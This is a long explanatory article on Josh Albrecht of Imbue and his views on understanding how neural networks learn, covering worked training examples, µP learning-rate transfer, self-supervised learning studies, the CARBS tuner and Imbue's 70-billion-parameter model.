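# Josh Albrecht on research methods and understanding deep learning

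## Josh Albrecht, Imbue and the aim of understanding

Josh Albrecht is chief technology officer of Imbue, an AI company he co-founded with Kanjun Qiu, its chief executive. Imbue, formerly called Generally Intelligent, began as a small research lab. It has trained its own large language model and now makes open-source tools for people who write software with AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions on a user's behalf.

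Since 2020 Albrecht has argued in interviews, on the company's podcast and in research he co-wrote that people who build neural networks should understand how those networks learn. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets these numbers by working through examples. Many engineers therefore treat the network as a black box, watching its inputs and outputs and changing how they build and train it until the outputs improve. Albrecht considers this approach wasteful, given how expensive networks are to build.

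### From Pittsburgh to Imbue

Albrecht came to programming through video games. His father offered to buy him a new computer if he worked through a thousand-page book on C++, which he did, and in high school he programmed games part-time. Charlie You, who interviewed him in February 2021, recorded this in the show notes for Imbue's *A new AI research lab*. At the University of Pittsburgh, Albrecht meant to study computational neuroscience but felt the field was approaching its subject the wrong way. He joined an AI professor instead, and they published papers on machine translation and on interfaces for understanding languages. In a May 2024 interview, Practical AI's *Full-stack approach for effective AI agents*, he said he switched because the neuroscience professor was "a little bit too boring".

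He did his master's research before deep learning dominated the field, when support vector machines "were a really cool thing", as he recalled in Cognitive Revolution's *Imbue CTO Josh Albrecht on Creating AI Agents for Reasoning, Reliability*. A support vector machine is an older method for sorting data into classes. Researchers had a good mathematical account of how it behaved, which Albrecht still cites as an example of what deep learning lacks.

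He left research for start-ups because he doubted that anyone would use his tools or read his papers. One start-up offered anonymous web browsing, which attracted many users but was a poor business. Another, CloudFab, matched people who wanted objects 3D-printed with people who owned printers, and later used machine learning to estimate the cost of injection molding. The next, Sourceress, was a recruiting company. Its staff listed many attributes that a hiring manager might care about, trained a model for each one, and searched for candidates with the right combination. It worked, according to You's notes, but the founders concluded that it would not grow as large as they wanted and that incentives in the recruiting industry were badly aligned.

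Self-supervised learning drew Albrecht back to research around 2019. In this approach, a network trains on data without human labels by predicting or matching parts of the data itself. Earlier systems needed what he called "huge teams of human labelers", but now he could see networks finding patterns on their own in images, sound and text. The lab's founding date is slightly unclear. The biography in AI Engineer's *Josh Albrecht* gives 2021, but the lab published its first study in August 2020, and in an early podcast episode, Imbue's *Yujia Huang, Caltech*, Qiu still introduced it as "Untitled AI".

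Imbue's blog archive shows how far the company has moved since. It started with a study of how one self-supervised method learns from images. In June 2023 it published CARBS, an automatic tuner for training runs, and a theoretical paper on self-supervised learning. By late 2023 it had raised $200 million, a significant part of it for a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and had no product. In June 2024 it released tools, datasets and lessons from training a 70-billion-parameter language model. In October 2025 it released Sculptor, a workspace for running several coding agents side by side. In 2026 it released several smaller open tools, including mngr, which manages many agents at once, and Vet, which catches their mistakes. Imbue's interest in how networks learn continues mainly through Jamie Simon, a physicist and research fellow whose work it funds. Simon co-wrote the April 2026 paper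 proposing "learning mechanics", a physics-like theory of training.

Albrecht now spends his time on the tools. In Imbue's *learning mechanics*, a conversation from April 2026, Qiu introduced him as "a former machine learning researcher" who runs about 100 agents in parallel and ships about 50,000 lines of code a week. So he now speaks about theory as someone who hopes to use it. The theorists in that conversation are Simon and Daniel Kunin, a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley.

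### What training a network involves

The argument about black boxes is easier to follow with a model small enough to work out on paper, such as one that predicts how many minutes a bicycle courier needs for a trip. The data are records of past trips, but this example uses only one, of 2 kilometers in 6 minutes, to keep the arithmetic short. The architecture is the form of the calculation, here the distance multiplied by one adjustable number, or parameter, *w*. Imbue's language model has 70 billion parameters. The loss measures how wrong the model's predictions are, and training adjusts *w* to lower it. A common loss is the squared error, which for this trip is (2*w* − 6)². It reaches zero at *w* = 3, or three minutes per kilometer.

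Training starts from an arbitrary value, say *w* = 0, and moves it step by step toward a lower loss. The standard rule, gradient descent, multiplies the slope of the loss at the current *w* by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from *w*. The slope here is 8(*w* − 3). With a learning rate of 0.1, *w* goes from 0 to 2.4, then 2.88, then 2.976, and is soon very close to the correct value, 3. With a rate of 0.01, it reaches only about 1.7 after ten steps. With a rate of 0.3, it overshoots to 7.2, then −2.88, then 11.2, and the predictions get worse with each step.

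The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting that someone chooses before training. Others include the number of layers in the network and the width of each layer. Albrecht says a typical system has 10 or 20 of these "knobs". In the April 2026 conversation, Simon said that a large model takes hours, days or weeks to train, so engineers look for good settings on a small one. When they use those settings on the large model, they often find that they no longer work.

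The courier example also shows the difference between an empirical result and a theoretical one. An engineer who tries several learning rates and sees that 0.1 works and 0.3 fails has an empirical result. It is reliable for the cases tested, but it doesn't show what happens at 0.2 or with a trip of a different length. A theoretical result comes from reasoning about the procedure. Each step multiplies the gap between *w* and 3 by (1 − 8 × the learning rate), so the gap shrinks only if the rate is below 0.25. This covers every rate and explains why 0.3 fails. But the result holds only under its assumptions, and the loss of a real network has no formula this simple.

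Most of what engineers know about large networks is empirical. Albrecht told Simon and Kunin that for five or ten years practitioners had thought of theory as "kind of useless or pointless", and that the gap between what worked and what anyone could explain had seemed to be growing. He has not given up on explanation, however. In the Practical AI interview he compared machine learning to physics at an early stage, when people had a rough grasp of the world from experiments well before they had good theories.

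### The podcast

Much of that rough grasp is never published. A paper reports the method that worked, and usually leaves out the hunch behind it and the attempts that failed. Albrecht and Qiu started the podcast, also named Generally Intelligent, in December 2020 for this reason. In *Generally Intelligent #0*, they wrote that researchers did share such things, but in reading groups, lab discussions and chats with friends, where only a few people heard them. They wanted to open those conversations to more people and to ask guests about their research process as well as their ideas. They made the show for other deep learning researchers and called a large general audience "an explicit non-goal".

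Albrecht co-hosts with Qiu, who tends to open the early episodes by asking about the guest's history and motives. Many of Albrecht's questions are about mechanism, such as what the alternatives are, what trade-offs each one involves, and what else could explain the result. In the first guest episode, *Kelvin Guu, Google AI*, Guu, a research scientist, wondered why language models are so good at continuing a pattern after seeing a few examples of it. He suggested, as "a complete guess in the dark", that models pick up the habit from the many lists on the web, such as ten things to do on vacation. Albrecht proposed an experiment to test this: "If you removed all those lists, would you still end up with the same?" Researchers call this kind of test an ablation. They remove one ingredient, train again, and see whether the effect remains. Guu agreed that this was one approach and mentioned another,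 influence functions, which estimate how much a single training example affects a given prediction. But he noted that with thousands or millions of similar lists in the data, the influence of any one of them might be too small to see.

Earlier in the same episode, Albrecht had asked how to avoid spurious correlations, patterns that hold in the training data by accident. Guu gave the example of a model meant to tell favorable product reviews from unfavorable ones. If all the toothbrush buyers in the data happened to like their purchase and all the fruit buyers did not, the model may learn to tell toothbrushes from fruit. It then gets excellent test scores but fails once real customers use it. Guu knew several remedies for cases where the researcher already knows which feature is misleading, such as giving some examples more weight than others, but he had no good way to find such features automatically.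 The exchange is a fair example of the show's purpose, since papers seldom discuss problems on which their authors have made no progress.

The podcast has since covered a wider range of subjects. In Imbue's episode list, most episodes from 2023 are about machine learning research. A political philosopher appeared in 2024, and by 2025 the podcast had turned to software and the distribution of power in society. The April 2026 conversation on learning mechanics returned to machine learning research.

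### The lab in 2021

You's notes on the February 2021 interview are the fullest account of how Albrecht wanted research to work, though much of that account is You's paraphrase. The lab did not share the academic pressure to publish constantly, so its members could think longer term and ask new questions instead of pursuing record scores on existing tests. Albrecht wanted people to follow their own ideas, however odd. Once a day the team held what it called a "hot tub", in which everyone asked one person about their recent work, sometimes at length. The team also tried to measure how quickly it was removing whatever slowed people down, and it built tools to run more experiments while keeping them reproducible, including an early hyperparameter tuner called "Auto Abe".

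The lab worked mainly with simulated worlds, on problems a small child can handle, such as grasping that things fall or that an object still exists when something else hides it. Albrecht's complaint about the usual image collections was that people choose what to photograph, and nobody photographs a blank wall. In real life, he said, "almost everything is boring", apart from a long tail of interesting things, so a system that has seen only the interesting things has learned from an unrepresentative sample. A simulator can include the boring parts too. It also lets the researcher, in his words, "tune these knobs", starting with a very plain scene and gradually adding detail to see how well a method holds up. If the method works on the plain scene and fails when a fifth kind of clutter is added, the researcher knows where to start looking for the cause. A failure on ordinary photographs doesn't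 show where to look, because everything in them varies at once.

The lab's first study was similar. The team rebuilt BYOL ("Bootstrap Your Own Latent"), a self-supervised method from DeepMind, and found that it worked only when the network contained batch normalization, a component that rescales the values for each image using the other images in the same batch. To explain this observation, the team hypothesized that batch normalization implicitly let the network compare each image with the others. You noted that this explanation was not final.

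This is a founder's description of a young lab that was starting to hire, so it is better evidence of what Albrecht wanted than of how well it worked. He told You that one of the pleasures of computer science is being able to follow everything that happens between a key press and a pixel lighting up, down to the electrons, and he urged newcomers not to fear "a bunch of rabbit holes". He wanted a similar understanding of neural networks, partly because he thought things were more likely to turn out well with "intelligence that we actually understand".

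### What understanding saves, and what it costs

By May 2024, with a cluster to pay for and a 70-billion-parameter model to train, Albrecht was arguing for understanding on financial grounds. He said on Practical AI that large systems are costly to train and that "it can be very expensive to just try a whole bunch of things". In his view, a team can easily waste a lot of time if it does not know what it is doing. If it understands its system, it knows what to change when it wants an improvement, and its results are solid enough to build on.

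Albrecht means a fairly modest kind of understanding. He compared a neural network to a machine whose operator does not know its exact internals but knows not to let it get too hot. He also compared it to a car. Hardly anyone could build one from scratch, he said, yet it would be strange to conclude that nobody knows how cars work, and he called the talk of black boxes "quite a mischaracterization". The car comparison somewhat overstates the field's understanding, because the engineers who design cars have a theory of engines. Two years later his company opened its announcement of the learning mechanics paper, Imbue's *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), by conceding that "we still largely don't know why" deep learning works so well. Both statements can be true, because knowing what makes training fail is enough to prevent many wasted runs but falls well short of explaining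 why deep learning works.

Albrecht objects to trial and error only when nobody learns from it. CARBS automatically runs hundreds of trials, starting with small ones that need little compute. It tracks how the best settings change as the scale grows, so a team can use the results on its next model.

Albrecht acknowledged that understanding a system takes more time and effort than hacking something together, and said this was why Imbue did not "necessarily have a product yet". He expected the wait to be worthwhile, but gave no figures for what the approach had saved, so outsiders cannot check whether it was. The delay is visible, since Sculptor came out about seventeen months after that interview. In *A more radical Imbue*, an essay on the Imbue site in January 2026, Albrecht recalled the worry of early 2025: "Will we ever ship a product?" The company responded with late nights, feature lists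 and a sprint to release, and he and his colleagues "got a bit burned out". He blamed their reaction to the pressure rather than the years of research, though a company already selling a product would presumably have felt less pressure.

The cost argument also applies most directly to people who pay for large training runs. Sculptor works with models from any provider, and a company that builds on other firms' models has fewer of these runs to save money on. Imbue's stated reason for supporting theory has shifted accordingly. In April 2026 it wrote that a proper engineering science of deep learning would make these systems "easier to build openly, harder to monopolize".

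## What he thinks theory can give practice

Albrecht told Simon and Kunin that practitioners had come to see theory as useless, and he asked them what had changed in the past year or two to make them optimistic.

In Imbue's April 2026 episode, Simon began his reply with what counts as theory. He said large AI companies now have teams measuring how each hyperparameter should change as a model grows, because the company that does this better may end up with the better model. When such a team finds a clean relation, such as one quantity growing as the square of another, a theorist can often work out why. Simon also thought that training methods had settled down enough to make large models suitable to study. Kunin said the obstacle is the number of parts that interact at once. It had never been secrecy, he said, because researchers know the data, the architecture and the learning rule, and can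 measure anything they like.

Simon, Kunin and twelve co-authors make the full case in the paper *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. They expect a theory that resembles mechanics. It would describe how a network's parameters move during training, mostly through averages over many weights, and it would make numerical predictions that experiments can refute. They offer five lines of evidence:

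- Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly, and the solutions show behavior that real networks share.
- Networks become easier to describe as their width or depth goes to infinity.
- Some overall quantities follow simple laws. The loss, for instance, falls as a power of model size, data and compute.
- Theorists can work out how certain hyperparameters should change with model size, which leaves a simpler system to study.
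- Different networks often arrive at similar results. Two image generators with different designs can turn the same random noise into nearly the same picture.

Although Imbue funds Simon's research, Albrecht questioned the last point. He said it came with "pretty big asterisks", since a network that has seen only red images could hardly converge with one that has seen only blue ones. Simon cited experiments in which vision and language models develop similar internal representations, but conceded that whether networks converge depends on how researchers measure similarity.

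One of the simple laws helps explain training but is hard to use in practice. In the courier example, the loss had a curvature of 8, and training failed at learning rates above 2/8, or 0.25. A real network's curvature changes as it trains. Jeremy Cohen, one of the co-authors, found with colleagues that when a network uses the whole dataset at every step, its greatest curvature rises to about 2 divided by the learning rate and stays there. At a learning rate of 0.1, that is a curvature of 20, the limit above which simple theory predicts that training will fail. Qiu asked how a practitioner would use this to choose a learning rate, and Simon said it was difficult to answer because so many other things affect the choice.

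### Moving a learning rate to a larger model

In his May 2024 interview with Practical AI, Albrecht said that if theorists find the right way to parameterize a language model, engineers no longer need to retune the learning rate as they scale it up. This is the aim of µP, or maximal update parameterization, a set of rules for scaling initial weights and learning rates so that settings tuned on a small model also work on a wider one.

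The best learning rate shifts with width because the same learning rate changes a unit's output more in a wider layer. A unit in a hidden layer of width *n* multiplies each of its *n* inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Before training, the weights are random, with a typical size of 1/√*n*, so positive and negative contributions mostly cancel and the sum stays around 1 at any width. Training updates push the weights in directions that match the inputs, so their effects add up instead of canceling. Adam, an optimizer widely used for language models, moves every weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, regardless of the gradient's size. If the inputs have a size of about 1, a single step changes the sum by about *n* times the learning rate.

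Suppose an engineer finds that a learning rate of 0.004 works best at width 256. Each step then changes the sum by about 256 × 0.004, or roughly 1. At width 4,096 the same rate changes it by about 16, which can easily wreck training. µP divides the hidden layers' learning rate by the growth in width, here a factor of 16. The new rate is 0.00025, so each step again changes the sum by about 1.

Lowering the rate for the whole network would not work as well. Greg Yang and colleagues (2022) explain in *Tensor Programs V* that the word embeddings, which turn words into numbers, change by the same amount per step at any width, so a lower rate would leave them almost untrained. µP does not lower their rate, and it starts the output layer with smaller weights.

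Yang's team tested the rules on several kinds of network. In a small image classifier with standard settings, the best learning rate shifted about tenfold between widths of 256 and 8,192, but it stayed stable with µP. On a translation task, settings copied from a quarter-width model made training diverge without µP, but with µP they did slightly better than settings tuned directly on the full model with the same compute. The largest test copied settings from a 40-million-parameter model of width 256 to a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 of width 4,096. Tuning took only 7% as much compute as training the large model, which beat the published model of that size. The new model also used a different form of attention and higher numerical precision, so the tuning may not explain all of the improvement.

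Simon presented this paper at Imbue's journal club when he joined, and then worked on the theory himself. In *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023), Yang, Simon and Bernstein replaced the long original derivation with elementary linear algebra. They measure a weight matrix by its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch an input. They show that for a network to keep learning features at any width, the norms of both the weights and each update should scale as √(outputs/inputs). In a square hidden layer, this ratio is 1 at every width. An update that lines up with the input and changes every weight by the learning rate has a norm equal to the width times that rate, so the rate must again be inversely proportional to the width.

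The theory explains less of µP's success than this suggests. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues trained language models of different widths and measured how closely the weight updates aligned with the inputs (*Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, 2025). The alignment µP assumes held only briefly at the start of training. After that, wide and narrow networks needed updates of the same size relative to their weights, whereas µP prescribes smaller relative updates for wide networks.

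Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, corrected this. In the common version, the shrinkage is proportional to the learning rate, so dividing the rate by 16 also makes the decay 16 times weaker. The wide network's relative updates end up four times smaller, and the learning rate transfers poorly. If the engineer makes the decay setting 16 times larger to compensate, the relative updates match and the rate transfers well. Kosson and colleagues conclude that µP acts mainly as a warmup, a period of smaller steps at the start of training, and that a stronger explicit warmup can largely replace it. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) gives a similar account of recent research.

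Mathematical proof covers still less, since *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) applies only to linear networks trained with plain gradient descent. Simon, Kunin and their co-authors accept that the theory does not fully explain how well μP works. Albrecht's example does show theory helping engineers, because the rule came from theory and saves a great deal of tuning. But an engineer who followed the theory and left weight decay unchanged would have got worse results than one who had also run the experiments.

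### What a linear network still learns

An ordinary network applies a simple nonlinear function between its layers, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. Kunin studies deep linear networks, which leave this function out. Nobody would use one in practice, because its layers are equivalent to a single layer, just as multiplying by 2 and then by 3 is the same as multiplying by 6. Albrecht said they are still worth studying because a deep linear network learns differently from a shallow one, even though the two are "mathematically kind of the same".

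Suppose the courier's trip times depend strongly on distance and weakly on headwind, with correct weights of 4 and 1. A shallow network has one weight for each pattern. With a loss of half the squared error, each weight approaches its target at a speed equal to the remaining gap. Both weights therefore get halfway to their targets at the same time, when the learning rate times the number of steps reaches 0.69.

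A two-layer network represents each pattern as a product of two weights, *a* and *b*. The slope for *a* is proportional to *b*, and the slope for *b* is proportional to *a*, so if both start near zero, neither moves much at first. When the two are equal, their product *u* grows at the speed 2*u*(*s* − *u*), where *s* is the target. Early on, this growth is exponential, at a rate four times as high for distance as for headwind. If both products start at 0.001, distance gets halfway to its target at time 1.0 and headwind at time 3.5. At time 2, the network has fitted distance almost perfectly and headwind only to about 5%.

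Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli solved the general case in 2014, under special assumptions about the data and the starting weights. The same order often appears in ordinary networks, which tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones. Albrecht thought this might help explain why networks do well on data they have not seen. That is plausible, but the strongest pattern in the data may not be a true one. In Guu's product review example, it could be the difference between toothbrushes and fruit, and a network with this bias would learn that first.

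### Learning in steps

Albrecht had already helped find similar behavior in self-supervised learning. Many self-supervised methods train a network to give two crops of the same picture similar embeddings, which are lists of numbers that describe the picture. The network could do this by giving every picture the same list, so the loss has to prevent that. In Barlow Twins, one such method, the loss is lower when each number agrees across the two crops and higher when different numbers carry the same information.

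*On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning* (Simon, Knutins and colleagues, 2023), which Albrecht co-wrote, reduces the network to a single linear layer and solves its training exactly. In this simplified model, the embedding gains one dimension at a time. Each pattern that the paired image crops share has a strength γ. If the weights for that pattern start at a small size *s*, the network learns it after a time of about −log(*s*²γ)/(8γ). With *s*² at one millionth, the network learns a pattern of strength 1 at time 1.7 and one of strength 0.5 at time 3.6. The loss drops by about one each time the network learns a pattern and barely changes in between. A simulation with 500 pairs of image crops matched the formulas closely.

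They then trained ResNet-50, a deep network for images, with Barlow Twins and two other methods, SimCLR and VICReg. The steps were clear when the starting weights and learning rate were small, but they blurred with ordinary settings, and the network seemed to learn some dimensions "a few at a time". BYOL, which the lab had rebuilt for its first study, did not immediately show steps.

The numerical predictions were less successful. Calculations based on the network's initial state agreed poorly with the ResNet results. Even when Simon and colleagues used the network's state after training, they could account for only a little over half of the space that the embeddings covered. The linear model correctly predicted that learning would come in steps, but it could not predict exactly what a realistic network would learn. Simon and colleagues suggested that self-supervised training is slow because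 weak patterns take so long to appear, and that an optimizer favoring those patterns might speed it up, but they left this for practitioners to try.

### Large networks and a glass of water

Theorists also simplify networks by imagining them infinitely large. In Imbue's 2023 episode with Simon, he admitted that this "sounds insane", since any useful network is finite. By 2026 he was comparing it to a box of gas. A physicist would struggle to predict the motion of 100 molecules, but with 10²⁰ of them the individual differences average out, and pressure, volume and temperature obey a simple law. Language models now have widths of around 10,000, which Simon thought was large enough for infinite-width calculations to be informative. How the network is scaled affects whether its internal features stay frozen during training, as they do in one version of the infinite network, or keep changing,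 as they do in real networks and in the version that µP describes.

This leads to what Simon, Kunin and their co-authors call the discretization hypothesis, which is that a real network is a rough approximation of an ideal one with infinite width and depth, endless data and infinitely small training steps. Similarly, engineers predict how a metal beam will bend by dividing it into small cells on a computer, and smaller cells give more accurate results. The hypothesis would explain why larger networks usually work better. The co-authors say that nobody has yet stated it precisely or proved it, but that a benefit of finite size that no other method could provide would refute it. Simon has shown that the hypothesis holds for random feature models, a simpler class whose internal features never change.

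Albrecht liked the idea because it made deep learning "so much less magical". He said that nobody understands exactly how water moves around in a glass either, but everyone knows it won't jump out, and a finer simulation won't show it jumping out. He thought that making a network larger similarly only improves the approximation.

The comparison proves less than he wanted. People are sure about the water because well-tested laws of motion and energy rule out a sudden jump, but nobody has a comparable law that rules out a particular behavior in a network. Even if the hypothesis is true, it means only that larger networks come closer to some ideal system, and what that system does would still be unknown. Simon pointed out that new abilities might appear once the approximation was fine enough, and Albrecht agreed that two particles would not make "a very convincing waterfall". So a small network's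 behavior may not show what a larger one can do, even if both approximate the same ideal.

### Experiments before theory

Albrecht thinks theory is already useful to practitioners, even though it is incomplete. In 2024 he compared machine learning to early physics and said that each partial result lets a team work "without having to guess and check quite so much". For example, an engineer can watch the overall size of the weights during training and, if it keeps growing, lower the learning rate or add regularization. Sometimes the observation comes first, and a later paper explains a trend that Imbue had already seen in its CARBS results. In Simon's similar account of the gas laws, chemists measured how pressure, volume and temperature were related, and the theory of molecules came later.

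One weakness of the comparison with physics is that people remember the early sciences that did lead to a theory. In the comments on *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, one participant compared the field to physics before the Standard Model, with the sun as the thing to explain. Another replied that physicists before the Second World War had explained far more about the sun than learning mechanics has so far explained about the mechanisms inside trained networks.

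*Quick paper review*, another post on the forum, recommends the 2026 paper to anyone serious about interpretability, the study of those inner mechanisms. The reviewer was least convinced by the paper's response to the objection that AI will understand itself before people understand it. Simon, Kunin and their co-authors respond that theory is already useful, that human experts will work alongside AI for some time, and that oversight requires a theory people can read. The reviewer doubted that current work is as useful as they think. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the review objected that the theory of data is too undeveloped. It is obvious, for example, that writing Ruby code is closer to writing Python than to designing a jet turbine, but it is not clear how to derive this from the loss functions of the three tasks.

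The co-authors largely grant the point about data, which is one of their ten open problems. They also anticipate the complaint that decades of work have produced no theory, and reply that deep learning's successes are recent, the field has grown, and major sciences usually took decades to develop. These are good reasons to keep trying, but not evidence that they will succeed.

Albrecht's claims were more modest than the paper's title. He said that this work might make systems "10% more efficient, and that's the cap", or it might show that the field had been "doing this totally wrong" and lead to a much simpler approach. The evidence so far is closer to the first outcome. µP makes an existing way of training cheaper to scale up, and none of his other examples has replaced that way of training.

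### What he means by "understand"

Albrecht had not really changed his mind since his 2024 car comparison when he asked Simon and Kunin in 2026, "why haven't we figured it out already?" He was using a stricter standard for understanding. In the car comparison, it was enough to know how to run and improve a system. Now he was hoping for a full account of what features a network learns, how it uses them to make decisions, and how this changes with scale, and he said "we're clearly not there today."

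By the looser standard, he was right in 2024 to object to talk of black boxes. But people who say nobody understands neural networks usually mean by the stricter one, and the researchers his company supports agree with them. Simon, Kunin and their co-authors open their paper by calling deep learning "famously a black-box learning method". Albrecht also said in 2026 that until researchers have the stricter kind of understanding, it will be hard to say much about these systems that is useful for engineering or policy.

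## How he runs experiments and measures models

Albrecht depends on experiments because no one can yet answer most of his questions from theory. The lab's first study, from August 2020, shows how he works and how a careful experiment can lead to the wrong explanation.

### Batch normalization in BYOL

BYOL, like Barlow Twins, trains on pairs of crops from the same picture. One network learns to predict a second network's output for the other crop, and the second network's weights slowly follow those of the first. The other leading methods of the time were contrastive, meaning they also pushed apart the outputs for different pictures. BYOL's loss has no such term, so it was unclear what kept the network from giving every picture the same output, which researchers call collapse.

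Imbue's *Understanding self-supervised and contrastive learning with "Bootstrap Your Own Latent" (BYOL)* (2020) describes how Albrecht and his colleague Abe Fetterman rebuilt BYOL from code they had written for a contrastive method. Their version did no better than chance because they had left batch normalization out of the small networks that follow the main image network. They then trained several variants for ten passes through a small image collection and tested how well a simple classifier could sort pictures using each network's outputs.

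Accuracy was 57.7% with batch normalization and 28.3% without it, about the same as a random baseline. Layer normalization, which rescales each image's values without using the other images, gave only 29.4%, so adding just any normalization to the extra layers wasn't enough. A contrastive loss with no normalization in those layers gave 44.1%, so the network could learn without it. They also measured the collapse directly. Without batch normalization, the outputs for different pictures had a similarity of 0.9999, where 1 means they point in the same direction. With it, the similarity was 0.27 for different pictures and 0.88 for crops of the same one.

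Batch normalization makes the implicit comparison they proposed by subtracting the batch average from each value and dividing by the spread. If three pictures produce the nearly identical values 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1, these become about −1.2, 0 and 1.2. The network can't give every picture the same output and has to learn how each one differs from the average. The post concluded that contrastive learning was "essential to its success".

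DeepMind replied two months later. In *BYOL works even without batch statistics*, Richemond, Grill and colleagues (2020) trained a larger network on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes of images. Accuracy was 74.3% with batch normalization and 0.1%, no better than chance, without any. But with better-scaled initial weights and no normalization during training, the network reached 65.7%. When they replaced batch normalization with group normalization and weight standardization, neither of which uses the other images in the batch, it reached 73.9%. They suggested that batch normalization mainly compensates for badly scaled initial weights, which hurt BYOL more than other methods because BYOL produces its own training targets.

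The observation held up, at least for the standard setup, but the explanation did not. *An Embedding Dynamic Approach to Self Supervised Learning*, a 2023 paper, still describes BYOL as "highly dependent" on batch normalization.

Imbue's *Appendix for "Understanding self-supervised and contrastive learning with 'Bootstrap Your Own Latent'"* (2020) already contained evidence against the lab's own explanation, because it reported several runs that learned something without any batch normalization. One of them used group normalization and weight standardization, the combination that later worked for DeepMind, but reached only 51%. The team regarded such runs as fragile because they needed careful tuning. The two labs' scores are not directly comparable, since the data and networks differed. But DeepMind had also adjusted the learning rate, the weight decay and the speed at which the second network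 follows the first, so an alternative that looks weak may only have the wrong settings.

### How CARBS searches

Few researchers tune thoroughly enough to rule this out. Fetterman, Kitanidis and colleagues (2023), in *Tune As You Scale*, cite an informal survey from a 2022 conference in which about three-quarters of respondents tuned five or fewer hyperparameters and nearly half did it by hand. Their paper, which Albrecht co-wrote, introduces CARBS, short for Cost-Aware Pareto Region Bayesian Search. It works as follows:

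1. Train a model and record its score and its cost, measured in training time.
2. Find the runs that no cheaper run has matched. They form the Pareto front, the best known trade-off between score and cost.
3. Generate candidates by making small random changes to the settings of runs on the front.
4. Predict each candidate's score and cost from all the runs so far. CARBS does this with Gaussian processes, statistical models that also estimate their own uncertainty. Another one predicts the best score already available at that cost.
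5. Run the candidate with the largest expected improvement over the front, after marking down any that are far from the front or likely to crash. Then repeat.

Suppose the best runs so far scored 60 after one hour and 70 after four. An ordinary tuner would compare a candidate expected to score 68 in two hours with the 70, which makes the candidate look unpromising. CARBS compares it with the score the front predicts for two hours, perhaps 65, which makes it worth trying. CARBS also reruns settings on the front from time to time, because one lucky result could otherwise misdirect the search.

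A line through the front then shows how each setting should change as the budget grows. Regular relations like this, between a model's size, data or compute and its best settings, are called scaling laws. µP derives one for the learning rate from theory, whereas CARBS measures one for every setting it tunes.

The first large test of CARBS was on ProcGen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. Fetterman and colleagues used it to tune 13 hyperparameters of PPO, a standard method for learning from rewards. With the best published settings, PPO averaged 0.79 of the maximum score after 12 hours of training per game. After nine days of tuning, it averaged 0.92 in the same 12 hours, beating every other published method that they knew of. The comparison somewhat favors CARBS, because it tuned each game separately and the 12 hours don't include the tuning. Still, PPO is a simple baseline,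 and it was much better than its published score suggested.

The second test was to reproduce DeepMind's Chinchilla study, which had worked out how to divide a training budget between a larger model and more data. CARBS tuned 19 settings over 340 runs, with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Fetterman and colleagues found that the best model size and the best amount of data both grow as compute to the power 0.50, as in the Chinchilla study. With 100 times the compute, the best model is therefore ten times as large and trains on ten times as much data. Their simpler method, which gives scaling laws for all the other settings, was less exact, with exponents of 0.51 to 0.55 for model size and 0.45 to 0.49 for data. At the far ends of those ranges, the best model for 100 times the compute would be 12.6 times as large and train on only 7.9 times as much data.

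On three smaller problems, CARBS did about as well as four existing tuners, with less variation between attempts. The paper recommends it for problems too large for those tuners, but says a rigorous manual study is still the best basis for extrapolating to larger models.

### From small models to 70 billion parameters

Imbue could afford only one full-size run in 2024, so it had to extrapolate from smaller ones. It first ran more than 1,400 small experiments to choose the mix of training data, and then over 400 more to see how the other settings changed with scale. Most of these models had between 300 million and 3 billion parameters. The team then trained one medium-sized model as a check. In a June 2024 interview, Latent Space's *State of the Art*, Albrecht recalled its size as "like a 14b one or something". Imbue's written account, *Open-sourcing CARBS*, gives 7 billion and is probably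 more reliable, since it lists the full settings.

The check and the 70-billion-parameter model both fell on the expected curve. From the check to the larger model, the learning rate dropped by two-thirds and the number of layers rose from 96 to 184. Imbue's *Training a 70B model from scratch* reports that the large run succeeded on the first attempt, without the sudden jumps in loss that often disrupt training.

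Although the prediction was accurate, the model did slightly worse overall on the weighted set of tests that Imbue used for tuning than Llama 2 70B, an older Meta model trained on about as much data. Imbue attributed this mostly to two difficult tests, on mathematics and science. A filter that removed web pages with unusual text seemed to help in the small runs, but Imbue found no benefit from it in larger experiments and suggested that CARBS had picked up a spurious correlation.

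### When better data is only better tuning

Albrecht told Latent Space that some changes to the training data had looked like improvements until his team tuned the other settings properly, and then many of the gains "kind of evaporated". This can happen because changing the data may also change the best learning rate. If the old rate suits the new data better, the gain appears to come from the data, even though tuning would have produced it anyway. Tuning alone can make a large difference. After training the 70-billion-parameter model, Imbue retuned only the short fine-tuning stage that followed, and the loss on its tests fell 12%, from 0.192 to 0.169.

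He was talking mainly about changing the mix during training, for instance by starting with general text and moving on to mathematics and code. He had expected this to work, but in many experiments it gave only "a tiny, tiny little boost". Jonathan Frankle, chief AI scientist at the data company Databricks, said in the same interview that his team had had "surprisingly good luck" with it. He said it helped most with models for a particular field and that the details mattered a lot. Albrecht agreed that the result might depend on the metric, the data and the schedule, and did not rule the method out.

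Neither gave figures, so the interview doesn't settle the disagreement. Their results may also be compatible, since Imbue wanted general reasoning ability and Frankle was thinking partly of specialized models. Ari Morcos of Datology, which sells data curation, takes a stronger view than Frankle. In Latent Space's *Better Data is All You Need*, he calls curation, including the order of the data, the most neglected way to improve a model. An experiment would persuade Albrecht only if it retuned the baseline as thoroughly as the new method.

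Albrecht thinks the choice of data matters. Imbue compared 11 sources in its 1,400 runs, and books and Wikipedia were much more useful than the rest. Python code was only about as useful as ordinary web text, even though questions about Python made up roughly 40% of the score.

### Measuring the probability of the right answer

These comparisons needed a metric that could detect small differences between small models. Accuracy is too noisy, Albrecht said, because it can swing by 10 or 20 percentage points at that scale. Training loss is precise, but it can't be used to compare datasets. Code is more repetitive than fiction, so a model trained on code may have a lower loss without being any more capable.

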